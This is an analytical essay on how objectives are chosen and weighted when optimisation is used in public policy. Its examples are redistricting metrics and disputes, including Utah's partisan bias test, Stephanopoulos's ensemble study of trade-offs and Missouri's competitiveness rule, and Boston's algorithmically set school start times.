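Although the organisers added the four scores without weighting them, the criteria did not count equally. The scores had very different ranges, and a criterion with a wider range has more influence on the total.

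| Criterion | Range of scores | Share of the combined range |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between the parties | 100 | 44% |
| Whole counties | 88 | 39% |
| Competitiveness | 23 | 10% |
| Compactness | 16 | 7% |

The simple sum therefore gave fairness about six times as much weight as compactness. Suppose two plans tie on whole counties. One is at the top of the range for both competitiveness and compactness, and the other is at the bottom for both. The second plan still wins if it scores 40 points better on fairness, because the first can gain only 39 points from the other two criteria. Some people would defend those priorities, but an entrant who read only the list of criteria would not have known about them.

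The obvious repair is to rescale each score so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1, but this makes the weights depend on which plans are entered. Suppose plan X beats plan Y by 4 points on compactness, where the range is 16, and loses by 20 points on fairness, where the range is 100. If they tie on everything else, X wins after rescaling, by 0.25 to 0.20. Then somebody submits a plan that scores 16 points below the previous worst on compactness. The range doubles, X's lead on compactness shrinks to 0.125, and Y wins with its lead of 0.20 on fairness. The new plan had no chance of winning but changed the winner, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

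Organisers can avoid this by fixing both ends of each scale before anyone enters, as the lung network did. They then have to decide how many split counties are as bad as the least compact map they can imagine. This means choosing weights again, but at least they do it openly.

Turning a written criterion into a number can also change what it means. The Brennan Center, commenting on the Ohio model, called preserving communities the most important idea behind redistricting after equal population and minority rights, and "one of the hardest to measure objectively". Split counties are easy to count, but that count gives a plan no credit for keeping together a neighbourhood that straddles a county line.

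### What a perfect efficiency gap allows

Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee proposed the efficiency gap, one of the measures in the Wisconsin study, to detect packing and cracking. It compares the parties' wasted votes, which include a winner's votes beyond half of the district's total.

Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker (2021), in *Political Districting without Geography*, show that the gap reduces to a short formula when every district has the same number of voters. If v is the smaller party's share of the vote and s is its share of the seats, then:

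gap = |s − 2v + ½|

The number of seats each party wins is the only feature of the map that affects the gap. In the state with 100 voters, plans U and C both give party A all five seats, so both have a gap of 30%, although C has four competitive districts and U has none. Plans P and D both split the seats three to two, so both have a gap of 10%.

The gap is zero when s = 2v − ½. A party with 40% of the vote then wins 30% of the seats, a party with 30% wins 10%, and a party with 25% wins nothing. So results can be far from proportional even when the score is perfect.

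The gap can also be zero when no district is competitive. Suppose a state has ten districts of 20 voters, and party B has 60 of the 200 voters. Party A wins nine districts by 15 to 5, and B wins the tenth by 15 to 5. Each party wastes five votes in every district, or 50 in total. The gap is therefore zero, even though every district is a landslide and B has 30% of the voters but only 10% of the seats.

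With the same voters, a plan that gave B a proportional three seats would have a gap of 20%, and a plan that gave B no seats would have a gap of 10%. A legislature that had to minimise the gap would prefer giving B no seats to giving it a proportional share.

Benadè and colleagues conclude that the efficiency gap is unsuitable as an objective. Their proof shows how bad a map with a perfect score can be, but maps with a small gap need not be that bad. A defender of the gap could add that the larger party usually wins more than its proportional share of single-member districts, so a test based on proportional seats would fail many ordinary maps. These points are a fair defence of using the gap as one warning sign among several, but they only weakly support telling a computer to minimise it, because the computer could then choose the plan with ten landslides.

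### Competitiveness rules with different winners

Missouri's voters approved such an objective in 2018, in a constitutional amendment on state legislative districts. The amendment defined competitiveness through the efficiency gap. An official would calculate each plan's gap from past votes, then recalculate it after shifting every district's vote by one, two, three, four and five percentage points in each direction. All 11 results had to be as close to zero as practicable.

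DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Measuring Vote Elasticity and Competitiveness*, worked out what this would mean if officials took it literally. A party's vote rises by ten percentage points between the two ends of the test, and the gap stays near zero only if the party's share of seats rises by 20 points. About a fifth of the seats must therefore change hands during the shift. These are the seats where the party's vote share is between 45% and 55%, so the rule requires about a fifth of districts to be competitive and forbids any more. Missouri's 163-seat House would have had 32 or 33 close seats and at least 130 safe ones. In Utah, no congressional plan that followed the same rule could have had a competitive district.

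Missouri's voters replaced the rule in 2020, before anyone had drawn a map under it. A year earlier, New Jersey's legislature debated an amendment that would have counted a district as competitive if its expected vote was within five points of the statewide average. The state was about 57% Democratic, so a district would have needed a Democratic majority to qualify. The proposal failed after widespread ridicule.

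More sensible definitions can still favour one party, and which one depends on the map. DeFord and colleagues generated neutral ensembles of districting plans for several states and counted the districts in each plan that fell between 45% and 55% in the 2016 presidential vote. They then kept only the plans with many such districts and recorded how the average number of Democratic seats changed.

| Map | Average Democratic seats, all plans | Average under the strictest rule that left any plans |
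|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, US House (8 seats) | 2.66 | 3.28 |
| Wisconsin, state senate (33) | 11.65 | 11.46 |
| Virginia, US House (11) | 6.35 | 6.67 |
| Virginia, state senate (40) | 21.39 | 21.16 |
| Georgia, US House (14) | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Utah, US House (4) | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The same rule helps Democrats in Wisconsin's congressional districts and Republicans in its state senate. In Utah it hurts Democrats, the minority party, because a mapmaker can create close districts by breaking up the one Democrats would win.

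Most of these effects are small, but filtering a neutral ensemble applies a rule only weakly. A legislature that had to maximise competitive districts would search for plans with as many as possible. When DeFord and colleagues ran such a search by hill climbing, they found plans for Georgia in which all 14 congressional districts were competitive, compared with a maximum of eight in the neutral ensemble. The plans with more competitive districts also tended to have more Republican seats. In Wisconsin's state senate, the search reversed the effect in the table, and plans with more competitive districts had more Democratic seats. So even after a state has settled on the criterion and the measure, how it applies them could change which party gains.

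All these figures are based on one election, and the ensembles left out rules such as the Voting Rights Act. The figures are better evidence that the effects are hard to guess than that any particular party would gain.

### Utah's fight over the test itself

Utah's Proposition 4 told mapmakers and courts to check for partisan favouritism with the best available methods, including "measures of partisan symmetry", but did not say which. On 6 October 2025, the day it adopted Map C, the legislature filled the gap. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 1011* required three tests of a congressional plan:

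- The *partisan bias test* shifts every district's vote by the same amount until the parties are tied statewide. The plan passes only if each party would then win exactly half the seats.
- The *mean-median difference test* compares a party's average vote share with its share in the median district. A plan fails if they differ by more than two percentage points.
- An ensemble test compares the plan with at least 4,000 simulated ones. In some circumstances, officials must first remove every simulated plan that fails the partisan bias test.

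In its brief, the Utah Legislature (2025) argued that each of the challengers' maps failed the partisan bias test, the mean-median test or both, and that they unduly favoured Democrats. This was a respectable argument, because partisan bias is a long-established measure of symmetry and Jonathan Katz, a leading authority on it, testified that no other measure of symmetry was valid.

Two invented maps of a state like Utah show why the challengers objected. Democrats have 38% of the vote in both.

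| | Map with one Democratic district | Map with none |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in each district (%) | 62, 32, 30, 28 | 44, 43, 33, 32 |
| Democratic seats | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Democratic seats if the state were tied | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias test | fails | passes |
| Mean-median difference | 7 points, fails | 0 points, passes |
| Efficiency gap | 1% | 26% |

The partisan bias test simulates a statewide tie by adding 12 points to the Democrats' share in every district. On the first map they still win only one seat, so the test rates it as biased towards Republicans. On the second they win two, so that map passes, although they would win none in an ordinary year. Political scientists call this the "Utah paradox". The efficiency gap ranks the two maps the other way round.

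Utah's Third Judicial District Court found the same pattern in the simulated maps. Jowei Chen generated 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's criteria, and 9,993 of them had a Democratic district. Only 11 passed the partisan bias test, and six of those had four Republican districts. In the ensemble from the legislature's own expert, Michael Barber, about half the maps had a Democratic district, compared with 6.5% of the maps that passed the test.

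Judge Dianna Gibson also had evidence that the test suited Utah poorly. Gary King, one of the test's creators, had written that it was appropriate only where control could realistically change hands. Republicans had won every statewide race in the legislature's index for 25 years, nearly always by more than 20 points. Sean Trende, the consultant who drew Map C, had told legislators that the test was much more useful for chambers with many districts. The legislature nevertheless applied it only to the four congressional districts and exempted its own chambers, whose maps would have failed.

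On 10 November Gibson blocked S.B. 1011 along with Map C. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the judge assessed the maps in a more "holistic" way. Gibson accepted the efficiency gap and two simpler statistics, read alongside a proper ensemble, but noted that every measure has drawbacks. Barber had recommended something similar, writing that being faithful to Proposition 4 meant using "multiple appropriate metrics" and reading them together.

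No higher court has decided whether Gibson was right about the tests. The Utah Supreme Court dismissed the legislature's appeal in February 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court declines Legislature's request to block new congressional map*. The U.S. District Court (2026) then considered a different question, whether a state court may impose a congressional map at all, and Gibson's map stayed in use.

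### The tied election that arrived

Gibson rejected the partisan bias test largely because a tied statewide election "simply does not occur in Utah", but a year later Utah came close to having one. Under the court's map, Democrats won one seat in November 2026, by 45 points, and Republicans won the other three. Schott (2026), in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, applied the same votes to the rejected maps. On Map C, Democrats would have led in two districts by about 17 points each.

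On each of the maps, the margins in the four districts average out to within a point of zero, so the parties' statewide totals must have been close. In those conditions the partisan bias test gave the right answer for Map C, which would have split the seats evenly. The map that Republicans had fought for would probably have cost them a seat. (Voters might have behaved differently with other candidates in other districts, so the comparison is approximate.)

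This does not make the test a good one for Utah. According to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026), Republicans won all four seats in 2022 and 2024 under the legislature's earlier map. One near-tie in decades is a poor reason to judge maps only by how they would perform in a tie. But it shows that the two sides were measuring different things. The partisan bias test measures whether the parties would do equally well if they were equally popular, while the challengers wanted to know whether the minority party would win any seats in a normal year. A state has to decide which of those matters more, and how likely it thinks each kind of election is, before a statistician can recommend a measure.

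### When people can settle a measure in advance

Vickrey wanted people to choose a formula before they could tell whom it would help. That ignorance makes agreement easier, but it also makes mistakes like Missouri's more likely. DeFord and colleagues advise states to model any competitiveness rule on real votes before adopting it, to repeat the modelling after each census, and to keep detailed formulas out of constitutions. This is sensible advice, but the modelling would also show each party how many seats it would gain or lose under the rule, making it hard to preserve the ignorance Vickrey wanted.

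The conflict matters least when a measure has little effect on who wins. For example, two parties could agree on a population tolerance for congressional districts without worrying about seats, but they would have more reason to fight over how strictly to protect counties.

People can also avoid the problem when every plausible measure ranks the plans under consideration the same way, because they can then adopt any of the measures, or none. A state could check this by scoring the serious contenders on every measure that either party proposes. If the rankings differ, the state at least knows which disagreement it has to settle.

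Otherwise, it would help to apply the majority's rule to the majority itself. Utah's legislators might have thought harder about the partisan bias test if it had applied to their own districts. A party would also find it harder to exploit a competitiveness rule that covered both Wisconsin's congressional districts and its state senate, where the rule favours opposite parties. But the effects will not always offset each other, and a measure that works for a chamber of 99 seats may make no sense for a delegation of four.

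Finally, a state can name the criterion in law and leave the measure open, as Proposition 4 did. Altman and McDonald favour something like this. They see no consensus on which formula best measures representation, so they would use formulas alongside an open process in which the public can take part. But somebody must eventually choose a measure when everyone knows which map it favours, and the parties will then fight over who chooses. In a related Utah case, the challengers asked the court to disqualify Michael Menssen, a new state supreme court justice who had signed a petition to repeal Proposition 4. The court refused, as Gehrke (2026) reported on 3 December in *Justice will not be disqualified from case over signing petition to repeal*.

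## Whether the competing aims conflict in practice

Disagreements over how to weight redistricting criteria, such as compactness and competition, matter only to the extent that the criteria conflict. Most courts and scholars have assumed that they do. In *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs*, Stephanopoulos tested that assumption with more than 14 billion random plans and concluded that conflicts among the main criteria are "generally weak to nonexistent". If so, mapmakers seldom have to make the choice that much of the argument over weights is about.

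### The belief that every plan sacrifices something

Stephanopoulos collects many statements of the older view that the aims conflict. David Butler and Bruce Cain wrote in 1992 of "both necessary and fortuitous conflicts" among the goals that most people consider paramount. Sam Hayes wrote in 2024 that criteria "necessarily conflict", so that choosing some excludes others. Roberts relied on this view in *Rucho*, and Justice Clarence Thomas applied it to racial gerrymandering in 2024.

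Conflicts within a single district are easy to find, but they need not show up in the scores of whole plans. Columbus, Ohio, has an irregular outline, so a district there cannot both follow the city limits and be compact. But Ohio has 15 congressional districts, and a mapmaker who gives up some compactness in Columbus may be able to recover it elsewhere.

### Fourteen billion random plans

Stephanopoulos used ReCom ensembles from the same project as Tapp and colleagues, covering the congressional districts and both legislative chambers of Florida, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin. Each of these 21 maps had 14 ensembles, each from a run of 50 million steps, for a total of 14.7 billion plans. The researchers kept and scored one plan in every 2,500, or about 5.9 million. Most of the main results come from a single ensemble of 20,000 plans for each map, which is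 plenty for describing typical plans but far less evidence than the 14.7 billion figure suggests.

The main measures were:

- *Compactness*: a district's area divided by the area of the smallest circle that encloses it (the Reock score), averaged over all districts.
- *County splitting*: how far the plan divides counties, weighted by the number of people affected. A score of 1 means that no county is split.
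- *Partisan fairness*: the size of the efficiency gap, whichever party it favours.
- *Competitiveness*: the winner's share of the vote above 50%, averaged over all districts.
- *Minority representation*: the share of districts where the candidate whom minority voters prefer wins, with more votes from minority voters than from white voters.

Stephanopoulos compared seven pairs of criteria that often come up in court cases and scholarship. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the plans in the same order, −1 means that they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means that one ranking tells you nothing about the other. These are the results for North Carolina's 14 congressional districts:

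| Pair of scores | Correlation | Do the aims conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness and county splitting | −0.06 | No, they help each other very slightly |
| Compactness and efficiency gap | 0.08 | Very slightly |
| County splitting and efficiency gap | 0.00 | No |
| Winning margin and efficiency gap | 0.14 | No, they help each other slightly |
| Minority representation and efficiency gap | −0.36 | No, they help each other |
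| Minority representation and the compactness of those districts | 0.01 | No |
| Minority representation and the splitting of those districts | 0.02 | Hardly at all |

The fifth row is the most surprising, because many scholars had argued that creating districts for minority voters packs Democrats and so helps Republicans overall.

Across all seven states, Stephanopoulos could calculate 143 correlations. About three-quarters were between −0.1 and 0.1, and only nine exceeded 0.3 in either direction, a common threshold for a moderate relationship. Four of those nine showed a conflict between aims. The strongest was in New York's congressional plans, where closer races went with a larger efficiency gap (−0.58).

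An independent check gave similar results. The Algorithm-Assisted Redistricting Methodology (ALARM) Project had used a different algorithm to simulate 5,000 congressional plans for each of the 44 states with more than one district, and had published them. Of 203 correlations in those simulations, 152 were below 0.2 and 33 were above 0.3. States with eight or fewer districts tended to have stronger correlations, probably because moving a single seat changes their scores so much.

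A plan that does well on two criteria might still have to do badly on a third. Stephanopoulos therefore looked for North Carolina plans that do well on all five of his criteria, and presents four that are in the top quarter for compactness, whole counties and competitiveness and in the top tenth for partisan fairness and minority representation. Such plans should be rare even if the criteria never conflict. If the criteria are unrelated, a random plan has a 1 in 6,400 chance of ranking that high on all five (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/10), so a set of 20,000 random plans should contain about three. Someone drawing maps by hand could try hundreds without finding one, and might reasonably conclude that the criteria conflict.

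### Starting from a court's plan

Stephanopoulos also suggests that people believe the aims conflict because they imagine adjusting one particular plan. To test this explanation, he took the congressional plan that court-appointed experts drew for North Carolina's 2022 election. The plan was nearly perfect on several measures of partisan fairness and also did well on the traditional criteria. He started 100 ReCom runs from it, stopped each after 100 steps, and averaged the scores at every step.

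Compactness and county splitting both got steadily worse as the runs moved away from the court's plan. Partisan fairness also got worse while competitiveness improved, so those two aims did trade off. But the main ensemble, which came from a far longer run with a random starting plan, contained 948 plans that were more compact than the court's and also split counties less. For each of the other six pairs of criteria, many plans beat the court's on both. Looking only at the nearby plans would have made the court's plan seem very hard to improve.

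The short runs are weaker evidence of local conflict than they look. ReCom changes districts at random, so a run that starts from an unusually good plan will drift towards ordinary ones whether or not the criteria conflict. The 948 better plans matter more. They make up less than 5% of the ensemble, so the court's experts had done well, but the experts had not reached a point where improving on one aim required doing worse on the other.

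### How steep the frontier is

Conflict is unavoidable on the Pareto frontier, where what matters is how much of one criterion must be given up to gain on the other. Stephanopoulos plotted each frontier for two criteria and drew a rectangle with the frontier's two ends at opposite corners. He then measured the share of the rectangle that lay beyond the frontier, where no plan in the ensemble reached. A ratio of 0 means that one plan is best on both criteria, and a straight-line trade-off gives 0.5. For compactness and whole counties in North Carolina, the ratio was 0.165. Of the 143 ratios for the seven states, 137 were below 0.5 and 90 were below 0.25. On most of these frontiers, a plan that is extreme on one criterion can therefore gain a lot on the other by giving up a little of the first.

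This evidence is less independent than it seems, because weak correlations would produce gentle frontiers anyway. If two scores are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, a large random sample forms a roughly round cloud. Its frontier is close to a quarter of a circle, which gives a ratio of about 1 − π/4, or 0.21. Stephanopoulos also acknowledges that these frontiers come from particular samples and are very unlikely to be the true limits. An optimiser that searched beyond the samples could find a steeper or gentler exchange rate.

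Optimisation results so far mostly support Stephanopoulos. McCartan described trade-offs as "inherent to the redistricting process", but the Iowa frontier he computed sloped gently except at its ends. Altman and McDonald found flat frontiers among Ohio plans that members of the public had drawn to score well. Stephanopoulos also cites a study that optimised compactness and Black representation together in nine southern states and found only a slight trade-off.

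The comparison with enacted plans is stronger, and the limits of the samples do not matter here, since a random plan that is better than an enacted plan on both criteria also belongs to the full set of lawful plans. In 114 of the 143 cases, at least one random plan was better on both criteria than the plan the state had in 2022. The median distance from those enacted plans to the frontier was more than four standard deviations. Illinois's congressional plan averaged more than ten, and North Carolina's court-drawn plan averaged only one. Most of the enacted plans that reached a frontier did so on minority representation, probably because of the Voting Rights Act.

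### Studies that found a conflict

A random sample contains few extreme plans, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a state pursues one aim as far as possible. In *Little House (Seat) on the Prairie*, Borodin, Lev and colleagues (2022) used an optimiser to search for such plans in North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They judged fairness by how closely each party's share of seats would match its share of votes, averaged over hypothetical elections in which that vote share ranges from 40% to 60%. In every state they found a nearly proportional plan, but it was much less compact than the most compact plans.

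In Pennsylvania, the most compact plan that Borodin and colleagues found scored 44 on the Polsby–Popper measure, which compares a district's area with that of a circle of the same perimeter and is scaled here to a maximum of 100. Their nearly proportional plan scored only 26, even after they had made it as compact as they could. The plan that the legislature adopted in 2011 scored 16 and was also less fair, so Pennsylvania could have improved on both criteria, as Stephanopoulos would predict. But it could not have had both near-proportional seats and the best compactness score, because the nearly proportional plan scored about two-fifths lower. Borodin and colleagues used older elections and a stricter idea of fairness than Stephanopoulos did, so the conflict may be larger or smaller by his measures.

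Stephanopoulos's seven pairs also leave out compactness and competitiveness. Tapp and colleagues found that plans with more compact districts, or with fewer county splits, tend to have larger winning margins. The average correlations were about 0.33 by the Polsby–Popper measure and 0.32 for county splits, with the same direction in all 21 maps. Correlations of this size would just pass Stephanopoulos's threshold for a moderate relationship, but they pool plans drawn under many settings, so differences between the settings may explain part of them. A compact district takes on the politics of its area, whereas a district with thin arms reaching all over a closely divided state would be closely divided too. The practical effect is small. In Wisconsin's congressional plans, the strongest protection for counties raised the average winner's share from 58.0% to 58.9%. When Tapp and colleagues counted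 competitive districts instead of averaging the margins, the link almost disappeared.

Benadè and colleagues proved that one conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the statewide margin between two parties is D, and every district has the same number of voters and the same winning margin, m. The smaller party's share of the seats must then be:

s = (1 − D/m) / 2

If the smaller party has 48% of the vote, the gap between the two parties, D, is 4 points. If every district is decided by 8 points, the smaller party wins a quarter of the seats. For it to win 40% of them, every district must be decided by 20 points. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds wherever the voters live and however the district lines are drawn.

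Proportionality and competition conflict badly if competition means that every district is close, but much less if it means that most are. In one example, a state has ten districts. Eight are almost tied, with each party narrowly ahead in four, and the larger party wins the other two by 20 points. The smaller party has 48% of the vote and wins four seats. This result is fragile, because a very small swing could give the larger party all ten seats. *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)* (2026), a study of Irish constituencies, gives a similar reason for not yet naming a best plan, which is that its frontier would probably change shape if the researchers wrote the objectives differently.

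### How far this answers Rucho

Roberts argued that a court enforcing the traditional criteria would have to rank them. Stephanopoulos replies that a court could simply require a decent score on each, because a state with a very poor score on one could almost always have improved it without doing worse on another. If a plan could not be improved in this way, the court could uphold it. This is a good answer for compactness and whole counties, the two traditional criteria he measured. A court would still have to decide what counts as a decent score, but it could do that without deciding how many split counties a given amount of compactness is worth.

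His answer to Roberts's other point, that compact districts pack city voters, is less complete. Stephanopoulos found almost no correlation between a plan's compactness and the size of its partisan bias. But ReCom tends to draw compact districts, so the comparison is mostly between compact plans and slightly less compact ones. If geography tilted all of them towards the same party by similar amounts, the correlation would still be close to zero. Borodin and colleagues found such a tilt. Every plan they optimised for compactness favoured Republicans, and in Pennsylvania the advantage averaged about 10% of the seats.

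Stephanopoulos's claim that the tilt is avoidable is better supported. The North Carolina ensemble has many plans that are almost perfectly fair by the efficiency gap and also do well on compactness or keeping counties whole. A state can find such a plan if it looks for one, although the most compact plan may not qualify.

The finding is most damaging to a state that defends a lopsided map as necessary for some other aim. Stephanopoulos imagines a challenge to North Carolina's current congressional plan, which Republican legislators adopted in 2025. The state could not plausibly blame compactness or county lines, because so many fairer plans respect both. It would also struggle to claim that it wanted close races, since the ten Republicans elected in 2024, under a slightly different version of the plan, won by a median of almost 20 points. Critics can reject such an excuse without agreeing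 on how to weight the aims, because a legislator who cares mostly about compactness and another who cares mostly about fairness could find a plan they both prefer to the state's.

### What is left to disagree about

The two legislators might still want to protect something that nobody scored. Stephanopoulos left out communities of interest because their boundaries are hard to define, and he warns that his conclusions apply only to scores for whole plans. A resident whose neighbourhood is split between two districts gets no benefit from a good average elsewhere. He also left out preserving the cores of old districts, which 11 states require or allow, and which could rule out most of the plans in his ensembles. Incumbents who want to keep particular suburbs would rule out more.

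Testing whether partisan fairness conflicts with other aims also requires a definition of fairness. Stephanopoulos used the efficiency gap and checked the North Carolina results with another measure. But in the ensembles of Tapp and colleagues, the average correlation between the efficiency gap and the mean-median difference was only 0.24. The choice between those two measures may therefore matter more than the choice between fairness and compactness. In *Implementing Partisan Symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues judged the widely used simplified symmetry scores unsuitable for redistricting reform. Ko and colleagues prefer to define fairness by whether local groups of voters have a justified complaint. Under that definition, fair plans were about as compact as the rest of the ensemble but had slightly more one-sided districts.

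People can also disagree about whether fairness applies to each district, each state or the whole country. Stephanopoulos hopes that good plans can represent people well both in their own districts and in the legislature as a whole. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) models a trade-off in which reducing misrepresentation statewide eventually increases it within districts. A post on Election Law Blog quotes Stephanopoulos defending Democratic gerrymanders of congressional districts, though not of state legislatures, because they advance "a fairly constituted House". The post's author strongly disagrees. A plan that is biased within its own state may make the House fairer by offsetting another state's bias, so someone who wants fairness within the state and someone who wants it in the House can want opposite maps.

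Even if everyone settled on one definition of fairness, each party would still want more seats. The efficiency gap depends almost entirely on how many seats each party wins, so making a plan fairer by that measure means moving seats from one party to the other. Stephanopoulos finds that this doesn't make districts less compact, which also means that compactness does little to limit who wins. He accepts this, and calls it "child's play" to design a severe gerrymander that respects the traditional criteria. Borodin and colleagues drew a North Carolina plan in which Republicans would have won all 13 seats, and it was more compact than the plan the state was using.

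Since *Callais*, challengers under the Voting Rights Act must also meet the state's partisan goals, a condition that Stephanopoulos expects to be "insuperable in many cases". If a legislature wants 10 of 14 seats and its challengers want 7, no plan can satisfy both, however many are drawn.

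## Whether writing the objective down opens the dispute or hides it

In many public decisions, people do not know what they disagree about, unlike a legislature that wants 10 of 14 seats and challengers who want 7. An official who works by hand can give several reasons for a choice without saying which mattered most, but one who uses an optimiser has to give it an objective. Some scholars expect this requirement to bring disagreements about values into the open. Others expect officials to present the result as the computer's finding, which would hide the disagreement.

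School timetables are a better test of these expectations than districting, where rival parties study every map closely however the state produced it. Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to choose when their schools would start, and most parents had no experts of their own to tell them what the model was doing.

### Two expectations about explicit aims

*"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) argues that machine learning will force policymakers to be more explicit about their aims. For example, a minister can promise that a benefits office will be both generous and hard to cheat, but whoever builds a program to flag suspicious claims must decide how many honest claimants it may flag for each cheat it catches. If the government then has to explain the program's decisions, it has to reveal that number, and people can dispute it. Coyle and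 Weller think the public may have to debate such trade-offs.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about the law. A manager who turns down a job applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, so a court can struggle to tell whether the manager discriminated. If an algorithm ranked the applicants, an investigator can check what outcome it was built to predict, examine its data, and run it again with some details changed. Building an algorithm also requires people to be specific, which makes trade-offs between values visible.

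Kleinberg and colleagues write that the benefits they describe "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable legal requirements. Coyle and Weller warn that technical explanations will often work only if the organisation using the system is trustworthy and accountable.

The historian Theodore Porter gave reasons in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) to expect that writing the objective down will hide the dispute. He argued that officials turn to strict calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed formal cost-benefit rules for its dams and waterways under pressure from powerful opponents, while French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, relied more on their own discretion. A calculation lets an official make a decision while appearing only to report one. Treating "optimal" as a sufficient reason to act, one of the errors that Laufer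 and colleagues identified, has the same effect. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman, in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), calls "the machine says so" a potentially powerful source of legitimacy.

There is also a case for leaving aims vague. In Brookings' *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy*, Coyle writes that in politics "it is often possible and even desirable to avoid spelling out conflicting aims". Some councillors may vote for a park because they like trees and others because it will raise house prices, and they can build it without settling which reason is better. Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, made a similar point about judges in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). So even if a formal objective exposes a disagreement, exposing it might wreck a compromise that was working.

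If the optimists are right, we should expect opponents of an optimised plan to argue about its aims and weights, and officials to have to defend those choices. If Porter is right, we should expect officials to appeal to the calculation, and opponents to struggle to find out what trade-offs the officials made.

### An objective for Boston's schools

Goodman reports in an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review that Boston's public schools spent $120 million in 2016 on 650 buses for nearly 30,000 students. In spring 2017 the district held a contest, with $15,000 in prizes, for programs that could plan bus routes and school start times. Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won both parts.

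The routing problem had a fairly uncontroversial aim, since few people want a city to run more buses than it needs. The team's program assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (2020) reports that the program cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. That was close to 50 buses. The district kept the routes, and Goodman puts the saving at $3 million to $5 million a year.

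Start times also affect how many buses a district needs. Suppose three neighbouring schools each need ten buses. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten may be enough. Cheaper timetables therefore spread out the start times, but most Boston parents wanted their children to start between 8:00 and 8:30.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin described their method in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It scores a timetable by adding up penalties for single schools and for pairs of schools:

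total penalty = sum of a(s, t) over all schools + sum of b(s, t, r, u) over all pairs of schools

Here t is the start time of school s, and u is the start time of school r. The term a(s, t) measures how unsuitable t is for s (for example, 7:30 for a high school). The term b(s, t, r, u) estimates how much the two start times together add to the cost of the buses. This is a *quadratic assignment problem*, which is notoriously hard to solve. Boston's operations chief told reporters there were "1.8 octodecillion" possible arrangements, which is about the number of ways to give each of 120 schools one of three start times.

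The mathematics does not determine the penalties. The district began asking the public about its priorities in late 2016, and held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses. It decided that more high school students should start after 8 a.m., fewer elementary pupils should finish after 4 p.m., and students with special needs should have suitable times. It also wanted lower transport costs and an equitable balance. Goodman found in a presentation to the Boston School Committee, the district's governing board, that the district had chosen these goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

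A score built from the winning goals has no penalty for change, so the program will move a school's start time by two hours for any improvement in those goals, however small.

### What the new timetable would have done

The proposed timetable did very well on the goals the district had chosen. *Bus Routing Optimization* estimates that it would have saved a further $12 million a year. Goodman and WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) also gives figures by race.

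| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students of all ages starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

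Among students of all ages, about 54% of each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, and every group would have been better off than before. That is a strong case for calling the plan equitable. But in the bottom three rows, the gap between Black and white elementary pupils would have almost disappeared because early starts would have become much more common for both. A Black family with only young children would have been more likely to get an early start under the plan than under the old timetable.

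Equity could also have meant spreading the disruption evenly, or giving the best times to the families who most needed them. Goodman writes that officials never fully examined these competing ideas.

It was not clear whether racial equity was part of the objective. Goodman says the model optimised for a smaller disparity between white and minority students. Tommy Chang, the superintendent, told parents that the new times would be more balanced because "race was not used as a factor". The two statements may be compatible, since the program could have reduced the disparity without using data on race, but a parent who heard both would not have known whether the district had set that reduction as a goal.

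### Sixteen days in December

The School Committee voted unanimously for the change on 6 December 2017, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. The next evening the district published each school's new time. WBUR (2017) counted 105 of 125 schools with a different start time. Seventeen would start at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10.

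More than 4,500 people had signed a petition against the timetable by that Sunday, and more than 8,000 eventually did. More than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's next meeting, where some parents carried signs saying "Families over algorithms". The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households would find it hardest to adjust. Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December.

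Some of this fits Porter's account. Officials had talked about the astronomical number of arrangements, and Chang had defended the timetable by citing "an abundance of research" supporting later starts for older students and earlier ones for younger students. Parents at the Henderson School struggled to get a more specific answer. The district had promised exceptions for schools like the Henderson, which teaches many children with serious medical needs, but the school's start would move from 8:30 to 7:15. In WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), one parent said, "I question the human aspect of the algorithm." On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the scheduling program with a different time for one school.

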